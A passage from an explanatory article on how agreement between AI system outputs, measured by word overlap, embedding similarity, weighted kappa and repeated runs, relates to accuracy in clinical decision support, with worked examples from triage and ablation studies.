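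Word overlap is a looser measure. One version divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Give 2.5 mg of morphine intravenously" and "Give 25 mg of morphine intravenously" share five of seven words and score 0.71, although the second is a tenfold overdose. "IV morphine 2.5 mg" means the same as the first sentence but scores 0.43 against it.

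The same calculation works for lists, such as possible diagnoses. If one run lists heart attack, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and acid reflux, a second run that leaves out one of them scores two-thirds, whether the missing diagnosis is the reflux or the clot.

Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning. A separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way. The score often depends heavily on wording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that funding "may be available". Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

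*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity is below 0.60. One instruction told staff to withhold a study drug from anyone who reported chest tightness. Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a similarity of 0.96, so the check raised no alarm. It missed all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, with similarities between 0.83 and nearly 1. It did particularly badly on changed quantities and weakened obligations ("must" to "should").

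The likely reason is that reversing an instruction often takes one word, while restating it faithfully can mean replacing nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding set-ups scored the paraphrase as closer than the reversal in about 79% to 90% of comparisons. Embeddings can therefore carry some information about reversals, but a fixed similarity cut-off on real text mostly detects differences in wording. The test sets had only ten pairs in each category, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

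This affects how to read *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, which used embedding similarity to compare each model's 20 prescriptions for the same patient.

| Model | Average similarity | Share of texts that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.950 | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.903 | 70% |

For a patient with knee arthritis and a risk of falls, GPT-4.1 produced 20 different texts and Gemini produced only two, yet both had an average similarity of 0.984. The count of unique texts was not very stable, though, as Gemini produced 11 for the same patient when the test was repeated.

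GPT-4.1's advice could have changed even where similarity was high, since a different weight or number of repetitions might barely affect the score. Sorting the prescriptions by intensity gives better evidence of consistency. For the four patients with medical conditions, GPT-4.1 recommended low-intensity strength training in 98.8% of its outputs. Gemini's prescriptions for one of these patients had an average similarity of 0.946, but 17 of the 20 did not specify the intensity of strength training clearly enough to classify. They still scored near the maximum for safety wording, because that score only records whether warnings and similar phrases are present.

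A language model did this sorting. Such a judge can also assess whether two outputs recommend the same thing, and it handles paraphrases better than word overlap does. But the judge makes errors, and its verdicts can vary between runs, as Normand and colleagues found when they had theirs mark the same output repeatedly. In the exercise study, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models being compared.

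Developers can test a judge on pairs with a known difference before relying on it. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) had language models score pairs of identical reports and pairs that differed by one negation, such as "with disc lesion" and "with no disc lesion". A judge that gives both kinds of pair similar scores is unsuitable for clinical text.

Sometimes no automatic method of measuring agreement works. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tried to compare models' diagnoses and treatment plans with notes by clinicians at a Swiss hospital. Word overlap failed because the notes were terse and full of local abbreviations, and embedding similarity failed because the models' answers had a different structure from the notes. Three clinicians rated the outputs instead.

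It is better to have the system fill in separate fields where possible and to compare each with a suitable measure. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, did this for pathology and radiology reports and used embedding similarity only for free text and lists. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts reversed decisions separately from text similarity.

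An overall agreement score that averages across fields can hide differences between them. In a set of Dutch tumour reports, Spaanderman and colleagues averaged figures that included agreement between human annotators of 0.91 for the type of disease and 0.41 for the type of specimen. The first figure is an embedding similarity and the second is an accuracy score for fixed categories, so the gap may come more from the measures than from the annotators.

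### Do all disagreements count the same?

Unweighted agreement counts every mismatch equally. If two systems differ on 60 of 1,000 triage cases, their agreement is 94% whether they differ over minor injuries or possible heart attacks.

Weighted measures give partial credit for near misses. On a five-level urgency scale, linear weights give a credit of 1 − d/4, where d is the number of levels between two outputs. Levels 2 and 3 get 0.75, levels 2 and 4 get 0.5, and levels 1 and 5 get nothing. Quadratic weights give 1 − d²/16, which is more credit for small differences, so levels 2 and 3 get 0.94. Weighted kappa uses these credits to calculate both observed and chance agreement, as does Gwet's AC2, the weighted version of AC1.

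These weights depend only on the distance between the two levels. If all 60 disagreements are between levels 4 and 5, which both mean the patient can wait, agreement with linear weights is 98.5%. It is also 98.5% if all 60 are between levels 2 and 3, although some of these patients may need a doctor straight away.

To distinguish the two situations, someone has to weight each type of disagreement by its clinical consequences. If a disagreement between levels 4 and 5 counts for 1 point and one between levels 2 and 3 counts for 20, the totals are 60 and 1,200. The weights can reflect how serious a disagreement is, but not which system is wrong. When one system returns level 2 and the other level 4, either the second has missed an emergency or the first has raised a false alarm, and it takes a reference answer to tell which.

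Weighting errors by harm is difficult, because specialists may not agree on how harmful an error is. Farajiamiri and colleagues asked two radiologists and a senior trainee to rate the likely consequences of each wrong answer from the models as low, moderate or high. The raters' observed agreement was 0.35 and chance agreement was 0.34, so Fleiss' kappa was only about 0.02. According to these ratings, 72% of the wrong answers could have had moderate or serious consequences, but three other raters might have produced quite a different figure.

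Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest that the raters may have combined several judgements, such as how bad the harm would be and whether someone would catch the error in time. Asking about these separately might improve agreement. Unless agreement improves, a weighting such as 20 to 1 depends largely on who sets it, and a different group of clinicians could reverse a ranking of systems based on it.

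## What can agreement prove about correctness?

Suppose each case has exactly one correct answer. If two systems give different outputs for the same patient, at least one of them is wrong. If their outputs match, they are either both right or both wrong. These two facts let us derive limits on accuracy from agreement, without any reference answers.

### Two limits

Let a and b be the error rates of systems A and B, and let D be the share of discordant cases, on which their outputs differ. Every discordant case contains at least one error, so the two error rates together must be at least as large as D:

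D ≤ a + b

For the other limit, suppose system A makes more errors than system B. Even if A is wrong everywhere that B is wrong, A must also be wrong on a further a − b of the cases, where B is right. The outputs differ on all of those, so D is at least the difference between the error rates:

D ≥ |a − b|

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 stored triage cases through its current system and then through the same system with a new base model, and the urgency levels match on 840. The disagreement rate D is 16%. The two error rates add up to at least 16%, so the average of the two accuracies cannot exceed 92%, and the accuracies differ by at most 16 percentage points.

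Agreement puts an upper limit on the two systems' accuracy but no lower limit. Both systems could be wrong on all 840 matching cases. They could also both be wrong on the other 160, for instance if one returned level 3 and the other level 4 for patients who belong in level 2.

Agreement gives a useful lower bound on accuracy only if the accuracy of one of the systems is already known. If the current system is right on 90% of these cases, the new one must be right on between 74% and 94%. But the 90% figure has to come from checking the current system against reference answers.

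The first limit also corrects the ceiling that Normand and colleagues placed on their medication system. With 87.8% self-agreement, the true ceiling is 93.9%, halfway between 87.8% and 100%. The accuracy they observed is less than two points above this corrected ceiling, and the difference could be due to chance rather than the system's influence on the clinician.

### How much should agreement raise confidence?

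The limits only describe what is possible. How much a matching output should reassure a nurse depends on how often the two systems make the same mistake.

Suppose two models each choose the right answer from five options in 80% of cases. If their errors are independent, meaning that one model's mistake on a case makes a mistake by the other no more likely, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their errors are also spread evenly over the four wrong options, they choose the same wrong option in a quarter of those cases, or 1% of the total. They therefore agree in 65% of cases, and their shared answer is right in 64/65 of these, or 98.5%.

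Now suppose the two models are both wrong on the same 10% of cases and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of these. Each model is still 80% accurate, so both are right on 70% of cases. They agree on 76% of cases and are right on 70/76 of these, or 92%. If the models made all the same errors, they would always agree, and their agreement would add no information beyond either model's output alone.

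| How the errors overlap | Both right | Same wrong answer | Agreement | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 1% | 65% | 98.5% |
| Partly shared | 70% | 6% | 76% | 92% |
| Fully shared | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

Agreement can therefore rise while its value as evidence falls. A developer who saw only the agreement column would prefer the bottom row, where both models give the same wrong answer for 200 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 10 when their errors are independent.

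The agreement rate does not show which row applies. Two models that are each 87% accurate and err independently would also agree on 76% of cases, but would be right on more than 99% of those. The partly shared row is hypothetical, though its 60% is not extreme. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

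Errors can overlap even if the models have nothing in common, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two models are always right on the easier half of cases and each is right 60% of the time on the harder half. Their errors there are independent, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer a quarter of the time. Each model is then right on 80% of all cases. They agree on 70% of cases and are right on 97% of these. On the harder half, where a clinician most needs help, they are right on only 90% of the cases where they agree.

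Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness when there are fewer possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. If each model is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of yes-or-no cases and are right on 94% of those. With five options and equally likely wrong answers, they are right on 98.5% of the cases where they agree.

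Agreement can be more informative on open-ended questions, because there are more ways for wrong answers to differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used agreement among four models to choose between candidate answers, and the method worked best on competition mathematics. Liu's "shared-error floor" is the share of cases on which every model gives the same wrong answer, an error that no measure of agreement can detect. The floor was zero on two sets of 30 competition problems and 14.3% on a broad multiple-choice exam.

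### The jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a panel comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem applies to majority votes between two options and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. Competent voters are each right more than half the time, and independence means the same as it did for the two models above.

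Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy increases with the size of the panel and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a panel of three, 94.2% in a panel of five and 98.0% in a panel of nine. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

Unanimity is even stronger evidence under the same conditions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the formula. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p, a unanimous panel is right with probability

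1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^K)

If five advisers answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 80% of the time, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. But the user can't tell from unanimity alone whether all five are right or all five are wrong. If the advisers tend to make the same mistakes, unanimous errors can be much more common than that figure implies.

Independent advisers should also disagree fairly often. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of votes, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of them. If advisers dissent less often than would be expected from their accuracy, and neither easy cases nor differences in skill explain it, they probably share errors. Checking this requires knowing how accurate the advisers are, which again takes reference answers.

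Independence rarely holds in practice. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" among human voters and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but better than small ones. For language models, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine provides about as much information as two independent votes.

Attempts to make the independence assumption hold tend to undermine the competence assumption, a tension that *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes as fundamental. Suppose several models decide whether patients with chest pain need urgent care. For four-fifths of patients the decision is straightforward, and each model is right 90% of the time. The rest have a misleading finding, such as a normal first ECG during a heart attack, and each model is right only 40% of the time. Across all patients, the models'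 errors are not independent, because the misleading finding affects every model. Within the misleading group the errors may well be independent, but the models are not competent there because each is wrong more often than right.

Each model in this example is 80% accurate overall. A majority vote of five models is right for 85.7% of patients. A very large panel is right for nearly every straightforward patient and wrong for nearly every misleading one, so its accuracy falls back to 80%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) similarly concludes, for a general model of voting, that even a very large committee still makes errors when its members' errors are positively correlated.

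### Estimating accuracy without reference answers

If researchers knew how errors overlapped, they could calculate accuracy from agreement. Suppose two systems answer yes or no, are equally accurate and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is their accuracy. Agreement of 68% then gives an accuracy of either 80% or 20%, because two systems that are usually wrong match as often as two that are usually right. Researchers would need other evidence to rule out the lower figure, and both figures are useless if the errors are not independent.

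An experiment with image classifiers suggested that disagreement between models can indicate their error rate even when their errors aren't independent. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks with the same design on the same images, changing only random details such as the starting values or the order of the images. Two networks with equal error rates can have a disagreement rate anywhere from zero to twice that error rate, but the rate for these pairs was close to the error rate itself. On one set of small photographs in ten categories, networks with different starting values had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. Independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong categories, would have produced disagreement on about 55%.

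Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, under a condition called calibration. If the network is trained many times and the copies vote on each image, the group is calibrated when the share of votes for a label matches how often that label is correct. For example, among all images on which 70% of the copies vote "cat", 70% should show cats.

The proof is short when there are only two labels. On images where 70% of copies vote "cat" and 30% vote "dog", two randomly chosen copies disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. If the group is calibrated, 70% of these images show cats, and a random copy is wrong on 30% of those. The other 30% show dogs, and a random copy is wrong on 70% of those. The error rate is therefore also 42%. The two rates match for any other split of the votes, so they match over the whole set of images. Comparing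 two copies from a calibrated group therefore gives the error rate without reference answers.

If calibration holds only approximately, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that, without some prior reason to expect calibration, checking it requires labelled data, which defeats the purpose of using disagreement to estimate error without labels.

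Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason. They trained 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, and worse still on images from a different source. An estimate of the error rate matters most in these situations. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement was informative, but the theory did not explain why.

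*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a larger test that included medical images, compared ten methods of predicting how well classifiers perform on data that differ from their training data. One method used agreement between models. Each method was scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the classifiers in the right order of accuracy and −1 if it reverses the order.

| Test images | Rank correlation of the agreement method with accuracy |
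|---|---|
| Everyday photographs with artificial distortions | 0.99 |
| Microscope images of cells from different experimental batches | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays from a patient subgroup on which classifiers do poorly | −0.53 |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | −0.64 |

On the X-rays and tissue slides, choosing the classifier with the best agreement score would tend to select a less accurate one. The method did not fail on the cell images, but a hospital could not have known which result to expect without labelling some of its own images.

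These experiments used image classifiers, and repeated runs of a language model are not the same as separately trained networks. Still, researchers can test whether the share of runs that give an answer matches how often that answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 runs on difficult science questions with four options. For GPT-4.1, now an old model, the most common answer appeared in an average of 89% of runs, so two runs would disagree on at most about 21% of questions. The most common answer was wrong on 52% of all questions, and on 48% of those where at least 80% of runs agreed. A smaller check on three newer Claude models also found them overconfident.

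Agreement between different language models has sometimes tracked accuracy closely. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had three models infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings, and the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.98. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), models read the direction of symbols on eye charts. Each model, in each of its modes, matched the majority answer at almost the same rate as it matched the correct one (97.2% and 97.0% for the best example given, 44.2% and 43.0% for the worst). This worked because the majority was usually right. On one chart, the majority was right because every symbol pointed right and the models shared a tendency to answer "right".

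When models share a tendency that doesn't suit the data, they can agree on wrong answers. In *NepPlural* (2026), models labeled the viewpoint in Nepali comments about migration. When they had to choose a viewpoint for every comment, they agreed with each other but assigned viewpoints to comments in which human annotators saw none. Their labels were mostly sound on comments where both annotators did see a viewpoint. A check based on agreement between models would have accepted all the labels. A diagnostic system that must always name a disease could fail in the same way on patients who have none.

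In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the causes of pupils' mistakes in maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the human reference answers. Their consensus had a kappa of 0.57 against those answers, slightly below the best single model's 0.60.

Agreement seems more useful for deciding how much weight to give each model than for estimating how often each is right. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of nine small language models using only their answers to 1,560 questions. Their procedure starts with provisional answers, scores each model against them, gives the better-scoring models more weight, updates the answers and repeats until the scores settle. The weighted panel was right on 76.9% of questions, and weights based on reference answers did no better.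 A simple majority vote was right on 63.0%, and the best single model on 75.0%.

The procedure assumes that the models err independently given the correct answer, but Rozza and colleagues found that the models gave the same wrong answer more often than this assumption implies. The weights were still useful, but the panel's confidence was not, because it averaged 99.1%, more than 22 percentage points above the panel's accuracy.

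### When several answers are acceptable

Both limits depend on each case having one correct answer. For the woman with the sealed ulcer, a panel of doctors might accept either restarting her blood thinner now or waiting a few days. If one system recommends restarting it now and another recommends waiting, both may be right, so their disagreement does not prove an error.

Suppose evaluators count an output as wrong only if it falls outside the set of acceptable answers. The first limit no longer holds as it stands. It needs an extra term g, the share of cases on which the outputs differ but both are acceptable:

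D ≤ a + b + g

In the example with 84% agreement, D is 16%. If clinicians judge both outputs acceptable in 10 of those 16 percentage points, the error rates must add up to at least 6%, and the ceiling on average accuracy rises from 92% to 97%. If both outputs are acceptable in every discordant case, there is no ceiling. Calculating g takes clinical judgement, so the ceiling now depends on experts too.

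The second limit still holds. When one system is right and the other is wrong, only one of their outputs is in the acceptable set, so the outputs must differ. If the systems agree on 84% of cases, their accuracies therefore cannot be more than 16 percentage points apart.

A low agreement rate is also harder to interpret when more than one option is acceptable. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, on cases with five options. If one option is correct and each model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the others, the models agree on 65% of cases. If two options are acceptable and each model picks evenly between them when it is right, with wrong answers still spread evenly, they agree on only 33%, although their accuracy is the same. If both models instead always prefer the same acceptable option, agreement returns to about 65% because of that shared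 preference, with no change in accuracy.

Models and clinicians probably disagree on some cases because the descriptions are ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* compared language models with anaesthetists who graded patients' risk from written descriptions. The models matched the clinicians' most common answer when the clinicians largely agreed, and the systematic mismatches occurred on descriptions that split the clinicians. The study attributes these mismatches mainly to ambiguity rather than to gross errors by the models.

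Clinicians may split between two grades because the patient is on the border between them, or because the case is difficult and some of them get it wrong. The split alone does not show which explanation is right. Asking each clinician which other answers they would accept would help. If those who chose grade 2 would also accept grade 3, the description is probably ambiguous, but if they consider grade 3 a mistake, someone is probably wrong.

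Evaluators can also preserve the raters' disagreement in such cases instead of forcing a single reference answer. *Objective Assessment of Ideomotor Limb Apraxia Using Markerless Computer Vision* proposes doing this in software that assesses movement disorders. If two of three raters consider a movement impaired, the software's target is about two-thirds instead of "impaired". However, evaluators still can't tell from a two-to-one split whether the third rater saw a legitimate alternative or made a mistake.

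Two acceptable answers can still cause harm if a system alternates between them. If the ward doctor gets advice from one run to restart the blood thinner today and the discharge team gets advice from another to wait a week, the patient may receive two doses or none.

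## What does it show when a full system agrees with its own variants?

A full system and its variant usually share a base model, so they will make many of the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either one is right. It is better evidence of how much the output depends on what differs between them.

In an ablation, a developer runs a set of cases through the full system, removes one component to make a variant, runs the same cases through the variant and counts the matching outputs. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the base model, its settings and the documents it can search. The developer makes a separate variant for each component and calculates an agreement rate for each variant.

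High agreement can mean two things. Suppose the chest-pain system gives the same urgency level with and without guideline retrieval for 98% of patients. The base model may have learned the guideline in training, which would make the system robust to a search server failure. Or retrieval may not be working, because the search returns irrelevant passages or the model doesn't use them. The developer can investigate by reading the passages and by swapping in a guideline that recommends something different. If the urgency level still doesn't change, the model probably isn't using the retrieved text.

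A component can also matter a great deal to only a few patients. If an allergy check changes the output for 1% of patients, the system gives the same output with and without it for the other 99%, but no hospital should remove the check on that basis.

Low agreement shows that a component changes the output, but not whether the change is an improvement. If removing retrieval changes the urgency level for 30% of patients, the retrieved passages might have been correcting the base model's mistakes or causing new ones.

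### Which output is right when they differ?

Suppose a developer tests two components on 500 cases each, and removing either one leaves 90% of the outputs unchanged. The 50 cases where the output changes could look very different for each component.

| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | 450 | 450 |
| Only the full system is right | 22 | 45 |
| Only the variant is right | 20 | 3 |
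| Both wrong, with different outputs | 8 | 2 |
| Accuracy lost by removing the component | 0.4 points | 8.4 points |

Removing the first component makes 22 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, so accuracy barely changes. Removing the second makes 45 right answers wrong and 3 wrong answers right. To find this out, the developer needs reference answers only for the 50 cases where the variant and the full system disagree. On the other 450, the two systems are right or wrong together, so those cases cannot affect the difference in accuracy. Without reference answers for them, though, the developer doesn't know how accurate either system is. In the first example, the full system could be right on anywhere from 22 to 472 of the 500 cases.

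McNemar's test estimates whether a split like this could be luck, using only the cases where exactly one system is right. If the component had no effect on accuracy, either system would be equally likely to be the right one in each of those cases, like a coin toss. In 42 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 20 occurs 88% of the time, so the first result is no evidence of a difference. In 48 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 3 occurs less than once in a billion tries. These probabilities are called p-values, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

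There is also an approximate version for larger counts. If b and c are the numbers of cases that only the first or only the second system gets right, it calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and counts values above 3.84 as significant. The two examples give 0.10 and 36.75.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies this formula to versions of a model that differ in how training rewarded their answers. Comparing two of the versions on 500 questions gives a p-value of 0.928. The published figures imply that their scores differed by one question, but that only one of the two was right on roughly 120 questions. Two versions can therefore be about equally accurate and still disagree often.

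A result that is not significant does not prove that a component is useless. With 42 informative cases, the split has to reach 28 to 14 to be significant, which would be a loss of 2.8 points in accuracy. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) reports a customer support example in which removing one component broke 15 of 132 cases and fixed 6. That is a loss of nearly 7 points, but the p-value was 0.078. A larger test might well have confirmed the loss.

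### How often does the full system disagree with itself?

Some of the discordant cases in an ablation would have appeared without any change to the system. Chen (2026) showed this by accident in *CausalOdyssey*. The system ranks possible rare diseases for a patient in four steps, each of which calls a language model. Only the first step can change the ranking. The other three add a verdict, a follow-up question and an explanation. When Chen removed steps that could not affect the ranking and ran the system again, the share of patients whose correct disease ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. A developer who did not know how the steps were connected could easily have attributed that change to the removed steps.

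The developer therefore needs to run the unchanged system at least twice. If those runs agree with each other on 91% of cases and with the variant on 90%, the ablation provides little evidence that the component matters.

A system's baseline rate of disagreement with itself can vary a lot between types of decision. In *Instability Floors*, a clinical system handled 16 invented patients ten times each, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs, where the instructions gave no criteria. A 10% rate of disagreement with a variant would therefore be well above the baseline for intensive care but below it for controlled drugs. Taking the majority decision from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%).

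Comparing the variant's disagreement with the full system only to the full system's disagreement with itself can also mislead, because the variant may be more or less stable. Suppose that for a borderline patient, the full system recommends intensive care in 60% of runs and the variant in 90%. Two runs of the full system will disagree 48% of the time, but a run of the full system and a run of the variant will disagree only 42%. The variant appears to agree with the full system better than the full system agrees with itself, even though removing the component changed the recommendation rate by 30 points. As with flip rates, the fair baseline is the average of the two systems' disagreement with themselves. Two runs of the variant disagree 18% of the time, so the baseline is 33%, and the 42% disagreement between the systems is clearly above it.

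Random variation is equally likely to favour either system, so it does not invalidate McNemar's test. But it adds discordant cases unrelated to the component, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

### Two triage systems tested with repeated runs

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a system that helps nurses find emergencies among WhatsApp messages from patients and their families. A language model extracts symptoms and context, such as the stage of pregnancy, and fixed rules written by clinicians then decide whether the message is an emergency. The researchers compared four versions, all with the same base model, on 427 messages. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

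| Version | Emergencies found (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides, using a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
| Model decides, using the clinicians' rules | 123 | 87 |
| TRACE without context extraction | 119 | 71 |
| TRACE | 119 | 73 |

When the rules replaced the list of danger signs, the system found 40 more emergencies but also raised 43 more false alarms. Jagga and colleagues also ran each version three times on a separate set of messages. The share of emergencies found ranged only from 86.1% to 87.0%, so run-to-run variation is very unlikely to explain the improvement. McNemar's test would support this conclusion however the individual cases were split. Even in the least favourable split, with 64 emergencies found only with the rules and 24 only with the list, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 attempts.

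TRACE found 119 emergencies and missed 28 both with and without context extraction, but these equal totals do not establish that the two versions agree. They could have missed the same 28 emergencies or two entirely different sets, so they could disagree on as many as 56. The repeated runs have the same limitation, because the system can flag different patients in each run even when the total is stable.

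Jagga and colleagues kept the extraction step because clinicians need it to audit rules that depend on context, such as the rule that reduced movement of the baby counts as an emergency from the second trimester but not in the first. The step may have had little effect on the outputs because TRACE also uses a stored patient profile, which often contains the same information. The reference answers are also uncertain because the two clinicians who labelled the messages disagreed on 17% of them.

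Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested a telephone triage system. The system selects one of 314 nursing guidelines, has a language model answer each of the guideline's yes-or-no questions, and uses a fixed rule to turn the answers into a recommendation. In the main variant, the model reads the whole guideline and chooses a recommendation itself. On 566 invented scenarios, the full system was right on 95% and the variant on 90%.

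If two systems have error rates of 5% and 10%, the limits derived earlier mean that they agree on about 85% to 95% of cases. Measuring agreement separately adds fairly little information when both systems are accurate.

The researchers then ran each version ten times on 50 of the scenarios, scoring five broad levels of urgency.

| Version | Average accuracy | Output changed between runs | Right in all ten runs | Wrong in all ten runs |
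|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.6% | 3 scenarios | 47 | 0 |
| Model reads the guideline | 91.8% | 6 | 43 | 1 |
| Model with web search | 70.6% | 13 | 28 | 9 |
| Model alone | 65.8% | 10 | 28 | 12 |

Accuracy in the first two versions typically varied by about 2 points between runs, and the versions differed by 4.8 points, or fewer than three scenarios. A single run on a set this small could easily have given a misleading comparison. The larger set is better evidence because random changes in the results for individual scenarios tend to cancel out. The repeated runs also distinguish errors that occur every time from those that occur only in some runs. The model alone gave the same output in every run for 40 of the 50 scenarios, but it was wrong every time on 12 scenarios, usually by recommending more urgent care than necessary.

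These results may not apply to ordinary calls. The publisher of the guidelines wrote the scenarios, and each one tests a particular guideline question. On two outside sets of cases, many of which lacked details the guidelines require, the full system's accuracy was 41% and 58%. Janiszewski and colleagues did not remove the smaller steps one at a time, because the guideline procedure cannot be completed without all of them, and ablation is informative only when the remaining pipeline still makes sense.

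### What do most medical ablations report?

Most medical ablations report a score for each variant but not its agreement with the full system. The names of some scores can be mistaken for this kind of agreement. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), removing a memory component lowered "Gold Standard Consistency", which measures how well the advice matches reference answers, from 7.33 to 6.62. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (2025) reports a coefficient of agreement for its variants, but this measures agreement among the simulated specialists within a variant.

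Similar overall scores can hide large disagreements. Chen compared the full rare-disease system with a simpler method that uses no language model. Each put the correct disease first for about 36% of 1,122 patients. But the full system scored 16 percentage points higher on one collection of 624 patients with metabolic diseases, and far lower on two collections of published case reports. Since the overall scores were within a point of each other, the two methods must have ranked different diseases first for at least about one patient in six.

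A score can also stay the same when a component fails. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines how replacing the search component affects answers to general-knowledge questions. After one replacement, the search no longer found a relevant passage for 143 questions. The model had already been answering 119 of these incorrectly, so losing the passage could not lower its accuracy on them. It had been answering the other 24 correctly, and all 24 answers became wrong. Comparing the retrieved passages as well as the answers would reveal the 119 failures that did not change the score.

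### A direct comparison in emergency care

In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between a system and its variant. They ran 2,000 real emergency-department cases through Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could search 30 million medical paper abstracts. Each system predicted an urgency level, up to three suitable specialties and a diagnosis. Newer models have since replaced all three Claude models.

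Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same output with and without retrieval 83.9% of the time, averaged over urgency and specialty, the highest agreement between any two systems in the study. Gaber and colleagues suggest that high agreement between models can be a sign of quality, but these two systems share a base model, so they would agree often even if many of their shared answers were wrong.

Whether retrieval helped depends on the score. These are the results when the systems also received the patient's vital signs:

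| Score | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact urgency level | 65.75% | 64.40% |
| Exact level or one level too urgent | 77.15% | 82.40% |
| Specialty | 77.28% | 78.86% |
| Diagnosis | 69.77% | 70.26% |

The second score accepts a level one step too urgent because under-treating a sick patient is usually worse than over-treating a well one. The most urgent patients are an exception and must get exactly level 1. With retrieval, the system chose the exact level for 27 more patients but fell outside the accepted range for 105 more. The difference between the two scores is the share of patients given a level one step too urgent, which was 11.4% with retrieval and 18.0% without. Retrieval seems to have made the system less cautious, and a hospital might reasonably consider that worse overall despite the better exact score.

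It is unclear how much of the 16% disagreement comes from retrieval, because the comparison leaves out how often each system agrees with itself. Adding vital signs to the input should change some outputs, and it changed about 10% of them without retrieval and 14% with it.

The specialty scores may also be biased towards Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The hospital records did not name the right specialty, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the reference answers from the patients' final diagnoses. Four clinicians checked a subset and rejected 2.6% on average, although one rejected 9.2%. This is good evidence that most of the reference answers were acceptable. But several specialties can be acceptable for one patient, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably tends to choose the same one in its predictions as in the reference answers. This could account for some or all of its small lead.

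### What if only the instructions change?

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, tested how rewording instructions affected a related task, extracting facts from hospital discharge summaries. The test had no reference answers. Murin used three prompts to request the same information: one in ordinary prose, one that called for quoting the evidence first, and one in the form of a questionnaire. Murin ran all three on GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

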